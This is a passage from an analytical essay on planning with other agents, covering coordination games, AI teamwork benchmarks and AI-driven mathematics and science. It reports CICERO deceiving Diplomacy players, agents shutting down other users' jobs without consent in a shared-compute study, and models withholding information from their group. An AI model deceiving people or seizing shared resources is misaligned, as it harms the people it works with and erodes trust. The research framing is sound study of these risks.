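Mathematicians also haven't proved that each row of the table is harder than the one before. They know that P differs from NEXP, so cooperating agents with private information face problems that no polynomial-time method can solve. But nobody has shown that PSPACE differs from NEXP, or that the NP oracle adds anything to NEXP. If P equaled NP, the oracle would add nothing, so proving that it adds something would also prove that P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP is still open, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not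 expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine." In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

Bernstein and colleagues show that planning for two agents is NEXP-complete even when their combined observations would reveal the full state. If the agents could pool their observations at every step, they would amount to one fully informed agent, and the problem would be in P. Unlike the gaps above, this difference in difficulty is proved, and it arises even though neither agent is hostile to the other.

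Opponents who hide nothing can be easier to plan for than partners who cannot talk. Allen cites a result that places simple games of chance, in which two players compete but both see everything, within NP, a class known to be smaller than NEXP. These games are simpler in other ways too, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that private information causes much of the difficulty one might have blamed on conflict.

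Memory also affects how hard planning is. Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider plans without memory, which prescribe the same action whenever the agent sees the same thing, such as ordering 50 crates whenever fewer than 20 are left. For such plans, the problem is NP-complete with either one agent or several cooperating ones. Having partners no longer makes it harder, because each plan is a short table that a computer can check quickly. Allen also reports an earlier result that cooperation with private information drops to NP-complete when the agents share a reward and hardly affect one another except through what they observe. Firms often divide work roughly this way, with standing rules for each branch and few points of contact.

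Subject to these limits, the ladder suggests that other agents make planning harder even when none of them is hostile. A small example from Camerer and colleagues shows this without long histories. Each player can take a safe payment of 0.4 or join a venture that pays 1 if everyone joins and nothing otherwise. A player who expects the others to decide by coin toss will join with one partner, because her average return is 0.5, but not with two, because it drops to 0.25. All three would gain if they all joined, but the venture fails because each is unsure whether the others will. In experiments, larger groups choose the safe payment more often.

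In the cooperative results, someone writes all the agents' plans together in advance, so no agent has to judge its partners' character or work out what they want. The planning is difficult because each agent will act on information the others lack, but partners can remedy that by talking. The two managers who share a warehouse could phone each other every evening, and both would have reason to tell the truth. If the manager phoned the bluffing grower, she would still have to decide whether to believe him.

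## Why cooperative tasks also require models of other agents

Two friends have lost each other in a crowded theater with two doors. They can't speak, and all they want is to leave by the same door. Neither door is better, so studying the building won't help them choose, and each needs to know what the other is likely to do.

Two friends who each go left or right score 1 if they meet and 0 if they miss each other. A friend who always goes left scores 1 with a partner who does the same and 0 with a partner who always goes right. If she tosses a coin, she scores 1/2 on average with any partner, and no other method guarantees more. But two friends who know each other's habits can score 1 every time.

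The convoy's commander was better off because she could toss a coin, her best option against a skilled ambusher, without knowing anything about his character. The friends lose half of what is available if they know nothing about each other. If one of them learns that the other goes right nine times in ten, she can raise her average from 0.5 to 0.9.

An agent that assumes perfect play also gains from an opponent's mistakes but suffers from a partner's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games between an AI and a person. In the zero-sum game, the AI plays for a safe score of 3 and gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the other game, both players receive the same score. The AI aims for 8, but the person takes a wrong turn and both get 1, the worst possible result.

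### Overcooked and Hanabi

Carroll and colleagues tested this idea on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, and both earn 20 points. Some agents learned by self-play, practicing with copies of themselves, and others practiced within a small population of agents. The researchers also recorded people playing together in five kitchens, built a program that imitated their moves, and had a third kind of agent practice with it.

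The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second imitator, built from separate recordings to stand in for a person. The researchers recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practiced with the human model did better than the alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers guess this is because real people adapted to the odder agents. The two-doors problem appeared again in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the self-play agents usually walked one particular way around for each part of the job and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

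However, the winning agent needed little understanding of people. It treated its partner's next move as part of how the kitchen behaves, like the cooking time of the soup. That is level 1 on the scale of the strawberry manager, because the imitation partner captured people's habits but didn't represent their goals. The agent also couldn't take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because its imitation partner never adapted. The experiment shows that cooperation can require information about the partner, but not that it requires strategic modeling.

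An agent can learn to cooperate with people without training on recordings of them. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an Overcooked agent with many self-play partners, including early, half-trained versions of them. Because the agent had trained with many kinds of partner, it could work with a new one, and people scored higher with it than with an agent trained alongside a model of human play.

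But even a varied set of training partners can leave out preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with such a set that then played with someone who wanted to cook only tomato soup. The agent ignored the player's moves toward the tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions. All its training partners had been trying to score points, so it had never met one with a preference of its own. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent on deliberately different ways of sharing a kitchen. When 25 people played with it in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner.

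The card game Hanabi requires more modeling of other players. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, using a limited supply of hints about color or number. A player can learn more from a hint than its literal content by considering why her partner gave it. Self-play agents exploit this by inventing private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

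Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how poorly such codes work with new partners. Their self-play agents scored about 24 with their own copies, but averaged about 2.5 when paired with agents from separate runs of the same training method.

To fix this, they trained agents to avoid any code that depends on arbitrary labels, which raised the score between separately trained agents to about 15. They explain the idea with ten levers. Two strangers get a reward only if they pull the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Both should pull the tenth, because it's the only one each can expect the other to single out. Likewise, the friends in the theater could meet easily if one of the doors were painted red. Partners who know almost nothing about each other can sometimes coordinate by reasoning about what they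 both see.

Language models play Hanabi without special training, but not yet as well as experienced people. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 and other models below 10, while experienced human players score about 18 to 23.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive board game in which seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. An army usually needs another's support to advance, so players need allies, but nothing binds them to their promises.

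*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. In a two-player, zero-sum variant, self-play with no human data produced a superhuman agent. In the seven-player game, an agent trained from scratch settled on a style of play that did not fit with that of agents trained on human games. It needed support from players whose conventions it had never encountered.

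The same group then penalized an agent during training for straying too far from a model of how people play (Bakhtin et al., 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of this agent had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games.

CICERO, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, also negotiated in English. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, chose a plan, and wrote messages to fit it. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. CICERO had to predict how players would respond to its proposals, which takes far more than a record of their habits and puts it at least at level 2.

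### Language models as teammates

Language models coordinate with a partner more easily than Overcooked agents do in some ways, as one might expect from the amount of text about people they are trained on. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) found that language models, unlike agents trained by trial and error, coped well with unfamiliar partners. The models did well when the right move depended mainly on the surroundings but had trouble when it depended on what the partner believed or intended.

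*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each model first worked alone, with two partly hidden views of a maze that together showed all of it. Then two copies of the model each got one view and had to agree on every step. Nearly all the models did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. In one conversation, the first agent gave positions as row and column and the second read them as column and row, although either convention would have worked if both had used it.

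OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 as a pair when o3 spoke first, and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it specified a coordinate system, the starting point and the information it needed, while GPT-4.1 mini left most of this vague. The gap arose partly because o3 tended to imitate the style of whichever model had started.

An agent can also easily misread a partner's opinion if it doesn't know how firmly the partner holds it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a simple model where each clue changes the meaning of the next. Suppose Alice's first clue puts the chance that the answer is "yes" at 70%. Bob's clue will move this to either 85% or 55%, in this case 55%. Alice also has a second clue, which would lower 55% to 45%, so the best answer is "no."

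If Alice and Bob exchange only recommendations, both say "yes." Bob would also have said "yes" at 85%, so Alice can't tell what he saw or what her second clue means, and they settle on "yes." If Bob reports 55%, Alice can work out both and change the answer. With these numbers, partners who exchange only recommendations choose wrongly in a quarter of all cases. Language models do not get this benefit just by stating probabilities, because their stated probabilities are often biased. Correcting the bias improved their performance.

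Software is a more realistic test because people often change the same program at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to one program. The features are compatible but usually touch the same code. The agents work on separate copies, can message each other, and succeed only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

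Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but they did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents would agree on who edited what but never discuss which values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues closely read 50 failed attempts. In 42%, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, but the partner carried on as if it had not been told. Another 32% came from broken promises and 26% from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner that copying in both agents' code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section and then added it.

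### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Later tests used stronger models. CooperBench (2026) published a new round of its test in May, with a shared version-control system that let agents fetch each other's work. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, wrote 155 pairs of programming requests and gave each request to an agent that did not know about the other. In some pairs the two pieces of code had to fit together, and in others the obvious solutions conflicted, though a joint solution existed. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different person to serve. In one setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and fitting one in means moving somebody else's routine appointment.

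| Source | Task | Model | One agent handles everything | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | Two features | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% |
| CooperBench | Two features | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% |
| Mediratta and colleagues | Code that must fit together | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Mediratta and colleagues | Contradictory requests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
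| Paliskara and colleagues | Clinic, facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Clinic, facts spread over several calls | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 57% |

Newer models have not closed the gap in general. The difference for GPT-5.5 is small enough to be due to chance, but the differences for the other newer models are large. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 that another agent existed did not help significantly, and letting the two agents talk recovered only a small part of the loss.

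Organizing the agents' work often removes the loss, however. With one agent in charge of combining the work, GPT-5.5 teams passed 61% of the CooperBench tasks, more than a single agent did. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in different arrangements on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent solved 26. Two ordinary partners solved fewer, but two partners whose software enforced agreed working rules solved 28. In the clinic, three instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent without those instructions reached 84.3%.

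These tests probably also contain more conflict than ordinary work does. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) deliberately changed code that another agent was relying on, and the combined program failed in 97% of runs. But when they had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, they found only one such failure in 834 runs. The developers had probably resolved most conflicts before those changes became public, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between. In the constructed cases, one accurate message about the other agent's change rescued 82% of the runs.

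Cooperative agents also fail for reasons other than a poor model of their partner. When the facts were scattered, an agent on the Claude Opus 5 team ended up with all the relevant facts for 80% of the patients the team missed, but nobody booked the appointment. When larger teams shared a computing budget, many agents never acted. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, o3 earned only 17% of what its group could have earned, while the weaker o3-mini earned 50%, although both had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

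Cooperating well can also require very little insight into other agents. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a model decide whether it or a human partner should take the next step toward a shared goal in a maze. GPT-5.6 Sol always moved itself when its route was no longer than the person's, and it gave the person the first move 82.5% of the time when the person's route was shorter. This only required comparing two distances on a map. The human partners were four of the paper's authors, so the result is weak evidence about partners in general. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents running GPT-6 Astra coordinated through a shared store of notes in 50 of 50 trials without prompting, while agents running one of Google's Pro models never did. The differences between models came mainly from whether the agents wrote anything down.

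The table also suggests a way around the problem, which is to give the whole job to one agent, if it can do it, so that it needs no model of a fellow agent. A firm designing a bridge might give the calculations to a single system and avoid the two-doors problem inside the project. This doesn't work when the requests come from many people who do not know about one another, as in a large company's software. The clinic's single agent also still had to understand its callers.

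### One capacity or two

The argument about risk depends on what a model of a partner contains. A good partner predicts what someone intends, what she knows and which conventions she follows. These predictions don't have to include how to deceive her or gain power over her. The Overcooked agent shows that, at least in a narrow system, an agent can work well with people without any representation of their beliefs that it could use to mislead them.

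Yet the same prediction can serve different purposes. The friend who knows that her partner goes right nine times in ten can use that fact either to meet him or to avoid him nine times in ten. Communication brings cooperation even closer to manipulation, because a speaker choosing a helpful message has to predict what the listener will believe after hearing it, just as a liar does. When o3 explained its coordinate system, for example, it harmlessly influenced its partner to see the maze in a way that suited the plan.

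CICERO's designers trained it to be largely honest and meant its messages to match the moves it planned. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) examined its games in *AI Deception* and found that it deceived people anyway. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so this doesn't show that a system trained only on common-interest tasks would do the same. But CICERO needed only its ability to predict people and talk to them in order to deceive them.

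In a related dispute about animal minds, *Machiavellian Intelligence* (Byrne and Whiten, 1988) collected work on the idea that primates became clever largely by outwitting one another. In one of its best-known cases, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a root and then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. He may have learned only that screaming worked, without any idea of what his mother believed. The Machiavellian account also covers alliances, since an animal can cooperate with some companions to beat others.

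Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and Human Cognition*, accept that competition drove primate intelligence in general but argue that the distinctively human part grew out of cooperation. They point to shared goals, teaching and telling others useful things. Hare and Tomasello (2004) illustrate the difference with an experiment in which food was in one of two containers. Chimpanzees chose little better than chance when a person helpfully pointed to the right container, but did much better when a rival reached for it. They could apparently work out that the rival wanted the food, but not that the person was trying to help them find it.

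The chimpanzees had some skill with rivals but lacked a matching skill with helpers, which is evidence that social understanding has separate parts. The reassuring argument, however, depends on the opposite combination, a system that understands partners but can't manipulate them. Young children come closest, since they point things out to help others from about their first birthday and usually begin to lie a year or two later. But the early stage may be the same ability before they learn to use it for deception. The history of primates also doesn't settle how abilities will divide in a machine that learns from human writing, which contains plenty of both cooperation and manipulation.

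Current systems show that agents with the same powers can use them very differently. In the study by Paliskara and colleagues, agents shared a computing budget, and each had a command that could stop anyone's job. Agents running GPT or Qwen models shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, compared with 0.59 times for agents running Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for those running Claude Opus 5. Trials with such interference usually ended with a higher total score. Claude Opus 5's restraint therefore looks like a difference in inclination, and it is not evidence that the model couldn't have worked out what it stood to gain.

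## Science, engineering and logistics, task by task

Most jobs mix work on things with work on people, so a profession has no single place on the scale from level 0 to level 3. An engineer may size a steel beam in the morning and argue with a planning committee in the afternoon. If she misjudges the committee, she may lose the contract, but the beam will be no weaker. It therefore helps to separate the core of such a task, which is the technical problem, from its social setting, which is the funding, approval, rivalry and adoption around it.

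Three questions show how much strategic modeling a core needs:

1. Does success depend on what other people choose?
2. Do those people respond to whoever is doing the task?
3. Would influence over them improve the result?

A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand depends on when millions of people cook dinner, but nobody changes when they cook because of the forecast. For a wage negotiator, the answer to all three questions is yes.

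Influence over other people is nearly always useful somehow, so the last question covers only the quality of the technical result when money, staff and computing power are fixed. Without that limit, even theorem-proving would count as a task where influence helps, because a prover could search for longer if it persuaded its owner to buy more computers.

### Mathematics

Mathematics best supports the premise that some advanced open-ended work needs little strategic modeling. In 2026, AI systems did such work on problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve.

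In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because each inner point has four neighbors at distance 1 and every pair involves two points. A spacing of one-fifth gives about 6*n* pairs, because 12 different steps on that grid have length 1, such as 5 spaces across, or 3 across and 4 up. Erdős chose spacings that allowed more and more such steps as the grid grew, so his count rose faster than *n*. But it rose more slowly than *n* to any fixed power above 1, and he conjectured that no arrangement could reach such a power.

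An internal model at OpenAI refuted the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people then worked on the exposition with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The points of Erdős's grid can be treated as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model tried richer number systems, called number fields, and moved to larger ones as the number of points grew. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a simpler version, in which the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed excess, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture.

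The answer to all three questions is no. The points in the plane did not move in response to the construction, and its success did not depend on a rival's mistake.

People had missed the construction partly because they listened to one another. Erdős always believed the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks most of the human effort went into proving it. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the right part of number theory. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him that the conjecture might be worth attacking. He suggests that AI has an advantage because it can draw on so much of the literature and can more readily spend effort on claims that look unlikely.

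A result about matrix multiplication is even easier to separate from its audience. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about *n*^2.25. With 10,000 rows, *n*³ is a trillion and *n*^2.25 is a billion, though the actual number of steps also depends on a constant factor that could be very large. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an elementary proof that the faster method works, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Persuasive writing might lead a tired referee to overlook a gap, but it has no effect on Lean's check.

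A result in mathematical physics shows that proof-checking software still leaves one question to people. Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, and for decades nobody could show that its quantum version is mathematically well defined. OpenAI's AI produced a proof for the pure theory, without matter, and the company gave it to a committee of five physicists. Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, describes their refusal to publish the proof before checking it.

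Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

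The prover needed some knowledge of people, namely what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory." But textbooks gave that meaning before the proof existed, so the prover could look it up and had nothing to gain by predicting how five particular physicists would react.

The committee also complained that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited." This could offend everyone whose ideas were used, even if every line of the proof were correct. Credit is part of the social setting and can matter a great deal there.

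The same is true of a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about these equations. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI sent its prompt after hearing of progress by him and Levent Alpöge, who works for the rival firm Anthropic. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public. The company at first added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, and later issued a more strongly worded statement. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI chose what to work on and when in response to a rival, but the mathematical problem was the same for both sides.

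One might object that this defines the core too narrowly. Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the point of mathematics is to understand, and that proving theorems is only part of it. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. His explanation transformed algebra, while mathematicians essentially forgot Abel's proof.

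If Klainerman is right, a system that aims for the second sort of achievement may need some idea of what human readers find illuminating. That would be a modest model of partners. People can also take over this work. In the unit distance case, for example, the AI's argument relied on many prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin saw when he read it that a single prime was enough.

### Laboratory science

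Working out the shape of a protein doesn't require predicting what rivals will do, but deciding when to publish it does, because another team may be about to publish the same protein.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how this rivalry affects the work. Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, an archive where structural biologists deposit the shapes they find. From the almost 129,000 structures solved with X-rays between 1971 and 2018, they kept 20,434, mainly by limiting the sample to papers about a single structure and to the first structure of each protein.

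The archive suits the purpose unusually well because it contains objective quality scores, such as how fine a detail the X-ray data show and how well the finished model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it. It also records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited its structure, so the gap shows how long the team spent on the later stages. Hill and Stein estimated how attractive a protein looked in advance by predicting its citations from facts available at the time, such as the type of protein and the number of papers already written about it.

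They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure with proteins at the 10th. Those at the 90th were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's came out. Scientists finished these more important structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

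Three tests by Hill and Stein make a good case that the haste is caused by rivalry, and not by important proteins being harder. First, allowing for the size of the molecule made little difference. Second, quality fell less as proteins became more attractive in publicly funded groups whose mission is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. Third, in a survey experiment, researchers who were told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and run fewer checks.

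Later teams usually fixed the poor structures, but each fix generally took a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty in the cost of an experiment. Their data end before AI programs could predict most protein shapes well, so the races may look different now.

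The biologist in such a race doesn't have to know her rivals well. In Hill and Stein's model, the teams cannot see one another's progress at all. Suppose her structure would earn 80 units of credit today and 100 after three more months of work, but only 40 if another team publishes first. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting earns 100 − 60*q* on average, so she should wait whenever *q* is below one third. She can estimate *q* roughly from how often teams in her field have lost races. Deciding this way takes only level 1 reasoning, but it still harms the science.

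Choosing what to work on also depends on others. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community does better when its members spread over several approaches, even if they all agree on which is best. Suppose nine laboratories are trying to determine the same structure. One method has a 60% chance of working and another has 30%, and extra laboratories don't improve either chance. If all nine use the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. If even one tries the other, the chance rises to 72%.

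The ambition to be first can produce that spread. If all nine laboratories use the better method, each has a 6.7% chance of being first. A laboratory that switches to the other method has a 21% chance, assuming a coin toss decides who is first when both methods work. A second laboratory also gains by switching, but a third would not, so seven stay with the better method and two use the other. Michael Strevens defended the winner-take-all reward on related grounds in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Society gains little from a second discovery, so rewarding only the first discoverer encourages scientists to work where their effort adds something.

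In this example, a laboratory needs to know how many others are using each method, but it doesn't need to know what they believe about it. In an experiment that Camerer and colleagues analyzed, players entering a crowded market did something similar with one or two steps of reasoning. This kind of counting might also have helped with the unit distance problem, since nearly everyone was on one side of it.

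An AI given a fixed question seems to avoid all this, because someone else has already chosen the question. One test case is the system described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), in which many AI agents work on one research problem over repeated rounds and share a record of partial results, objections and failed attempts. After OpenAI's success with the unit distance problem, the researchers gave the same problem to their system, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, it wrote a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof.

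The agents could not look up what other groups were doing, and they didn't need to, because they could choose among approaches using their own record of what had failed. The people who ran the system did respond to another group, since they picked this problem after OpenAI had solved it. If they had been in a race, they could have given the system a deadline. Rivals can affect the quality of the work through a deadline, as Hill and Stein found among biologists, even if the AI doesn't know the rivals exist.

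Stellar Colosseum worked on mathematics, which needs no instruments or samples. An AI in a laboratory might have to change its question halfway through because a reagent fails or another group publishes the answer. People could choose the new question, but they would have to make such choices more often than in mathematics, which would slow the work down.

In some sciences, the core task also involves people. A patient in a drug trial may feel better because the doctor seems hopeful, and may say she feels better to please him. Influencing patients in these ways would raise the drug's score without improving the drug. Medical researchers therefore use a model of human behavior to design trials that keep this influence out of the results, by hiding from patients and doctors who is getting the real pill. An AI rewarded only for the score would have a reason to reintroduce that influence.

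### Engineering and planning

The core of engineering is simplest when someone else has fixed the loads. Suppose a flat steel bar sticks out half a meter from a wall and carries 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a large man, at its end. The greatest stress in the bar is

6*FL* / *bh*²,

where *F* is the force, *L* the length, *b* the width and *h* the depth. With a width of 20 millimeters and a depth of 50, that comes to 60 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 250. Halving the depth would raise the stress to 240 and leave almost no margin. A real component adds fatigue, corrosion, cost and a hundred possible shapes, which is why its design can be open-ended, but steel never answers back.

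Engineers have to account for people when they design a structure that people will walk on. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it began to sway sideways under the crowd. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further in the direction it was already moving. The bridge closed two days after it opened. The design's success depended on how pedestrians responded to it, but the engineers didn't need to model what pedestrians wanted. They could treat the crowd as a sideways force that grew with the speed of the sway. They measured that force, fitted dampers and reopened the bridge in 2002.

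A designer can often turn facts about people into fixed requirements. If mechanics tend to skip a bolt that is hard to reach, she can require that a standard wrench fit around every bolt. Whoever designs the part then has to leave a set clearance around each bolt.

Doing the same for a new tram line is much harder. Residents want a stop nearby but no noise at night, shopkeepers want to keep their parking, and the mayor wants to open the line before an election. If the likely route leaks, developers buy land along it and prices rise, so the route that was cheapest may no longer be. Opponents of one plan will study the next for weak points.

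Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because deciding what is wrong already favors some solutions over others. If a district's trouble is that its residents can't reach jobs, it needs a tram, but if the trouble is that the district has no jobs, a tram may help the remaining workers leave. The planner's work also has no definite end, and no test can show that a plan is correct. People can only judge it better or worse. The city also can't build a line, see how it works and then put everything back.

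Rittel and Webber's examples of "tame" problems, as opposed to "wicked" ones, include solving an equation, analyzing an unknown chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. Chess has an opponent, but both players agree on what counts as winning. Wickedness therefore comes from disagreement about the goal more than from hostility, and a housing scheme can be wicked even if no one involved is hostile.

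The core of this task is harder to separate from its setting. An engineer can design the tram's rails without considering what the mayor wants, and software can estimate the passengers on each possible route, but someone still has to choose the route. That means deciding whose wishes count, and the people affected will respond to each proposal with arguments, votes and lawsuits.

A planner's influence may improve the result or merely win approval for it. Persuading shopkeepers to try a month without parking may help them discover that they lose no customers, but a planner could also persuade them to accept a line that ruins them. Both look like successes if success is measured by approval. An AI that optimized for approval would have a strong reason to become good at persuasion, so this is one of the places where a task that sounds like engineering leads most directly to influence modeling.

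### Logistics

Logistics sounds like a single kind of work, but its cores differ as much as the bracket and the tram line do.

A van with 15 parcels can deliver them in about 1.3 trillion different orders. Routing software has to find a good route without trying them all, and most of the difficulty is mathematical. Success also depends on what customers choose to order and when other drivers choose to travel, but the dispatcher can use average traffic for the hour because one van doesn't change the traffic. A company with thousands of vans might slow a street by sending them all down it, and would then need a curve relating the number of vans to delay, like the pension fund's curve relating orders to price. The dispatcher can also shorten the route by persuading a customer to accept an afternoon delivery for a small discount.

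The beer game is a common-interest task in which the difficulty comes from the partners' orders. Management teachers have used it since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. Shipments take about two weeks, unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players can't talk, and they all want the lowest total cost.

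Small changes in demand grow as they move up the supply chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Suppose customers have been buying 4 cases a week and start buying 8. The retailer expects demand to stay high, so it orders 12 cases, 8 to cover sales and 4 to build up stock. If the others follow the same rule, the wholesaler sees a rise of 8 and orders 12 + 8 = 20, the distributor orders 36, and the factory brews 68. A rise of 4 cases at the shop has become a rise of 64 at the factory, even though nobody lied or panicked and everyone wanted only to keep costs low. The next week the retailer's order returns to 8, and the others start to cut back just as sharply.

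In the beer distribution game studied in John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), teams ran up about ten times the lowest possible cost, even though customer demand had doubled only once and then stayed constant. Players had to deal with one another's decisions, but their main mistake was giving too little weight to beer they themselves had already ordered but not yet received, so they ordered it again. Many blamed the customers and imagined that demand had swung wildly.

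In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four roles to a language model and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. Older models had roughly double the students' costs. Without special help, teams of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and teams of Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model, had costs 77% lower. With some extra rules and information, the best result was about 80% lower. Much stronger models were available by the end of 2026, so these figures probably understate how well AI can play the game.

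The agents were erratic, though. Over 30 identical runs, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 and was 8,644 at worst. Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not steady the Qwen agents, which suggests that their errors were systematic. Long and colleagues mention agents that overreacted to unfilled orders or neglected beer already on the way, as Sterman's human players had.

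It is debatable whether the game requires a model of other minds. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes it as forcing each player to build a mental model of the partners. But most of the changes that helped Long and colleagues' agents did not tell them what their partners were thinking. A limit on how much each agent could spend cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, because it stopped huge orders after a shortage. Telling every agent what customers were buying cut costs by 18%. Training on the whole chain's costs made the agents steadier.

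In experiments with people that *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarizes, players who could see everyone's stock still had swings, though smaller ones. A sensible ordering rule seems to matter more than this information. If all four players simply ordered what the next one down had ordered, the rise from 4 to 8 would reach the factory unchanged. That rule isn't perfect, since stocks run down while the first larger shipments are on their way, but players can follow it without modeling one another.

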